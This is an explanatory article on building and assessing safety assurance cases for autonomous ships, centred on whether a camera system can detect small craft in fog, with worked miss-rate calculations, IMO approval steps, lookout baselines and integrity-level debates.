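Most of the risk lies with small craft. In the earlier example, one is in the ship's path in fog 0.3 times a year. Suppose the port's rule keeps nine in ten of them away. The ship's sensors may miss up to 25% of the rest, since 9 misses in 60 approaches can't rule out a rate that high. If every missed craft leads to a collision, the rate is

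0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0075 collisions a year

or one in about 130 years. The claim allows one in 1,000, so the case fails. The port could repair it by keeping away 74 craft in 75. Alternatively, the developer could cut the miss rate to 1 in 30, which takes about 90 approaches without a miss to demonstrate, instead of the earlier 900.

The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. Sudden fog can make both fail at once, and the true rate is then higher than the formula gives.

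The sub-claim about recognising fog depends on an assumption that nobody can guarantee. The developer has to replace that assumption with an action by the ship, such as slowing down wherever there is no evidence that it could detect a kayak.

### Questions that expose a weak case

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers sometimes use the standard diagrams for safety arguments to document decisions they have already made. An assessor can check for this by asking for one speed limit, sensor or procedure that changed because of the analysis. If there isn't one, the analysis probably came after the decisions.

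**Does the test fog match the fog on the route?** All 60 staged approaches may have taken place in river fog on windless mornings. Sea fog usually comes with wind, waves and larger droplets. The submitter should list the visibility, wave height and time of day for each approach next to a few years of port records. If waves exceeded the highest test waves in 40% of the port's foggy hours, the tests cover at most 60% of those hours.

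**Are the safeguards independent?** The assessor can take one cause at a time, such as fog, salt, a power cut or an error in the ship's compass, and cross out every safeguard it would disable. If only one remains, the case depends on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes and for differences in the conditions each result covers. For example, 3,000 encounters in clear weather and 60 in fog, all without a miss, appear to support a miss rate below 0.1% when pooled, but the 60 in fog support only a rate below 5% in those conditions.

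A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety if the ship has rarely been exposed to the hazard. A ship that meets small craft in fog 0.3 times a year would expect only 1.5 encounters in five years. Even if it never detected small craft, it would have a 22% chance of completing those five years without a collision, because it might not meet any. The operator should therefore report the number of encounters along with the number of accidents.

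**Who guarantees each assumption?** It should be a named organisation that has agreed to do so and will report when it can't. In the table, the port guarantees two assumptions, but under the MASS Code the approval is between the submitter and the flag state. Unless the port signs a separate agreement, it may not know that the ship depends on its patrols.

### The five approval steps

Chapter 6 of the Code sets out five steps, which can overlap:

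| Step | What the submitter supplies | What to settle about fog |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations (how the ship will work), high-level risk assessment, draft list of what the ship must demonstrate | The lowest visibility in which the ship may enter port |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and software, deviations from existing rules, test plan | The tolerable miss rate and the number of encounters |
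| Testing, simulation and other checks | Procedures before each test, reports after it | Whether the trials included enough fog |
| Final approval | Final design documents, statement of compliance, proposed surveys and restrictions | Which open assumptions become operating restrictions |
| Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change | Which changes reopen the case |

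For the fog claim, the second step is the most important because the parties have to fix the number of encounters before testing starts. The test plan should also cover wrong and unexpected inputs, fallback states and any new hazards the tests create. IMO accepts simulation as part of testing, but not as a replacement for full-scale trials.

A provisional certificate lets the ship start work during the third step. The flag state can issue one before the full-scale trials if it has accepted any simulation results, the individual systems have passed their tests, and the submitter has updated the design documents. The flag state also specifies the period and area the certificate covers.

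A fixed trial period is poorly suited to fog. If the cargo ship has six foggy arrivals in a year and all go well, the true failure rate in fog could still be as high as 39%. The flag state could instead end the trial after a set number of foggy encounters, or exclude fog from the final certificate and add it later.

### The human lookout as a baseline

The basic criterion for approval is the safety "expected of a conventional ship". For the lookout, that suggests comparing the system with a person on the bridge, but the parties have to decide whether the standard is what the rules require or what watchkeepers actually do.

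Lookout practice can fall far short of the rules. *Scot Carrier and Karin Hoej report published*, from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), explains that UK ships and all ships in UK waters must post an additional lookout at night and in restricted visibility. MAIB asked the UK's maritime agency to make this clear to the industry. In 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast at about 16 knots. The Maritime Executive's *UK reports says neither ship had lookouts despite patchy visibility* reports MAIB's interim findings that visibility in the area varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles and that neither bridge had a dedicated lookout. At 16 knots, a ship covers 0.25 nautical miles in 56 seconds.

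Poor lookout also occurs on ships that don't crash. Seaways' *Scanning* describes a Liverpool John Moores University project in which experienced officers wore eye-tracking goggles in a bridge simulator. The data showed a widespread weakness in visual lookout, mainly because officers tended to look down at their screens. Out-Law News (2025), citing MAIB's annual review, reports that collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of falling in 2024.

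A system that only matches this practice would meet a low standard. "Expected" is better read to mean what a ship would do if it followed the rules, with a dedicated lookout and a safe speed.

In *Electronic Outlook*, Blanke, Hansen and colleagues in Denmark (2019) compared a camera system with ferry navigators, who wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded when they first fixed their eyes on an object. The camera system classified the same objects 24 seconds earlier on average (30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys). The differences had a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they follow a bell curve, the navigator was first for about 28% of objects.

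The average overstates the camera's performance because it includes only objects that both the navigator and the camera found. In a separate test on labelled images, the detector found every nearby buoy but only about a third of the distant ones. Navigators may also have known about some objects before looking at them, since the glasses couldn't show which radar echo a navigator was studying. Blanke and colleagues limited the comparison to daylight, so it gives no baseline for fog.

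ABB, which promotes electronic lookouts, proposes fixed tests instead. One test in its *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* is to detect a target that extends 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) above the horizon. In the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, that target would be about one pixel high, far too small for a detector, so a ship would need a sharper camera to pass.

According to Maritime Reporter (2021), ABB's criterion for reduced visibility is detecting a target at the visibility range. The result depends heavily on the target, so a usable criterion has to specify it. At that distance, the grey kayak from the earlier examples keeps only 0.5% contrast, which neither a person nor a camera is likely to notice.

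The team could measure a fog baseline fairly easily during the staged approaches. An officer on the bridge reports the dummy kayak on sight, and the team compares the distances at which the officer and the system detect it. Suppose that on 12 approaches only the system detects the kayak in time, and on 3 only the officer does. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. An officer who knows about the test will look harder than usual, so this baseline is a demanding one.

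Matching the officer's performance wouldn't prove the camera system's fog claim. If both first see a grey kayak at 115 metres, both see it too late for a ship that needs 245 metres. The officer can also hear a shout or a whistle. Rule 5 requires a lookout by hearing as well as sight, but the compact case above has no sub-claim about hearing.

### Prescribed levels or direct assessment

Engineers disagree about how to judge when there is enough evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 according to the risk. Higher levels require lower failure rates and stricter development methods. For functions needed at most once a year, SIL 1 means failing between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times the function is needed, and SIL 2 means failing between once in 100 and once in 1,000.

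Detecting small craft in fog is such a function. Without the port's rule, the ship may miss no more than one craft in 300, which requires SIL 2. If the rule keeps nine in ten craft away, the ship may miss up to one in 30 of the rest, which requires only SIL 1. The required level therefore depends on enforcement by a patrol boat that the developer doesn't control.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, of DNV, reject prescribed levels for technology that changes quickly. A level tells developers which methods to use because those methods have produced safe systems before, but learned detectors have no such record. A team could complete every prescribed code review without noticing that its training images contain no rowing boats seen against the sun. McGeorge and Glomsrud would have the assessor judge the work by the argument, checking whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient and whether outdated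 habits, bias or conflicts of interest have distorted the argument.

The drawback is that much depends on the assessor. Two assessors may disagree, and a developer may learn only after years of work that the evidence falls short. Commercial pressure is also harder to resist without a figure that everyone agreed on beforehand.

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, therefore keep the levels and add the three classes of AI from a 2024 technical report, IEC TR 5469. Existing standards are sufficient for class 1. Class 2 needs additional methods, and for class 3 no known methods reduce the risk enough. A camera network that stops learning before it enters service, with radar as a backup, falls into class 2. Developers then know early what they have to do, and auditors can check the same points on every ship. Barker and colleagues also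 want autonomy to increase in stages as evidence accumulates, and they offer their method as a source of evidence for a safety case, not a substitute for one.

Their worked example shows that the levels leave much unspecified. It lists what developers should specify about training data, such as object classes, weather and independent checks of the labels, but gives no required number of images or acceptable miss rate. A numerical target also needs evidence to support it, so calling a detector SIL 2 means little unless someone has tested it in the hundreds of encounters needed to support that number.

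The same problem arises in work based on the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. Jungbauer considers the standard unsuited to machine learning as it stands, and proposes starting with a fault tree and using explainable AI (methods that show what a network's decision depends on) to divide "AI error" into specific causes. For example, a detector might recognise ships by the texture of the water around them. A team could test for that cause and estimate how often it occurs, which it can't do for "AI error" in general. But Jungbauer's abstract sets no target rates, and an explanation that highlights the hull in ten pictures doesn't prove that the detector uses the hull in fog.

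McGeorge and Glomsrud accept numbers in a guarantee, such as a separation distance with its uncertainty, but they object to using a level to decide how much work is enough and to putting a probability on confidence in the argument. A flag state could agree a maximum miss rate at the second approval step, use the methods for class 2 as a minimum, and still reject a case that meets the minimum but has a poor argument.

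### What reopens the case

| Change | What it undermines | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Every test result from the old version | Held-back recordings, then staged approaches with the hardest craft |
| Replaced camera | Alignment, clean-lens reference, detection distances | Alignment check and a sample of approaches |
| New route or port | The match between test conditions and service; local guarantees | Port preparation and agreements |
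| Collision or near miss | The assumption that failed, on every ship that relies on it | The hazard analysis for that assumption |
| More small craft on the water | The expected number of encounters | The collision estimate |

The Code may not require a new survey or risk assessment when a detector is retrained. IMO expects an additional survey after major modifications, including software updates that may affect "compatibility, security and stability", but a retrained detector can run as stably and securely as the old one and still miss more kayaks. The operator should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, but if retraining leaves the concept unchanged, the operator doesn't have to repeat the risk assessment. The flag state and the submitter should therefore agree in advance to reopen the detection part of the case whenever the network's weights change.

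Accidents on other ships can also be a reason to review an assurance case. On 19 September 2025, a 22-metre crew transfer vessel, *Iceni Legend*, collided with *X18*, an uncrewed survey boat 4.58 metres long, in a wind farm off eastern England. The survey boat sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) says that investigators considered the conditions that day and how well the vessels could see and communicate with each other, but it doesn't yet give the causes. The operator of a similar boat can already check any assumption that other vessels will see it and keep clear. The cargo ship may also meet small uncrewed craft like *X18*, which have no warm paddler for its thermal camera to detect.

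Operating data can also weaken a claim without any accident. Suppose the ship enters service after 320 encounters with larger vessels in fog and no misses, which supports a miss rate below 0.9%. Over the following years it has 500 more such encounters and misses four. That is only 0.8%, but the combined result supports a rate below 1.1%, so a claim of "below 1%" no longer holds. (The calculation is Bayesian and starts by treating all miss rates as equally likely.)

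The count is valid only if the software hasn't changed and another source, such as port radar, shows which vessels were there. The annual survey is a good time to update it, since the Code includes an inspection of operating records. The case should state beforehand which results would lead to restrictions on the ship. For example, it could ban the ship from entering port in fog as soon as the supported rate passes 1%.

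### A case for every voyage

Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, argues for a new assurance case for each voyage. The ship, port, remote operations centre and communications network would each have their own case, and the operator would combine them for the planned trip. The operator would have to re-evaluate the combined case if the weather exceeded the planned limits or the ship switched to a mode of operation that nobody had assessed.

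This fits the fog claim well, because the claim's weakest parts depend on the port's patrols, berth and tug that day. But the cargo ship makes 200 arrivals a year, and nobody will write and review 200 full cases. It would be more practical to keep one permanent case and do a short check before each arrival. The check would confirm that the port has closed the fairway to small craft, a tug is available, the lenses and alignment are within limits, and the software is the approved version. If any of these conditions isn't met, the fog claim doesn't apply to that arrival.

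Twomey applied the method to four examples: navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in a remote operations centre and the loss of situational awareness. The examples show that the method can reveal dependencies between organisations, such as an anchored ship that needs outside help in a port that can't provide it, but not that it prevents accidents. Two of the outside reviewers asked for a real-world case study, and Twomey acknowledges that the fallback states still need validation in real conditions.

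The thesis leaves open who has to produce and maintain the evidence when several organisations share a system. It also raises the questions of who should pay an independent safety assessor, whether the assessor's findings are binding, and what happens if the flag state disagrees. These questions matter for the cargo ship because an assessor paid by the owner has a reason to overlook an assumption that nobody guarantees.

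### Reusable arguments from York and DNV

Every submitter currently has to work out most of this argument alone. "A Star to Steer By", a project by DNV and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is meant to change that. The Centre's York team will turn basic safety requirements into assurance case patterns and try them out on AI-based navigation systems. These patterns are argument templates that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. DNV will check that the requirements are practical for operators and regulators.

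DNV's research collaboration was still at an early stage at the start of 2026. *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits* describes "initial lines of enquiry" and names no finished patterns or publications. One student was due to work on assurance case patterns and the other on AI that uses world models (learned simulations of its surroundings), but neither had begun.

A pattern for navigating in fog would be most useful if it had required fields for the visibility in metres, the number of independent encounters and who guarantees each assumption. Without these fields, the pattern could make a weak case look complete. DNV helped to create the patterns and, because it also classifies ships, would be checking cases built on them. A trial by a flag state or a rival classification society would be a better test of the patterns.
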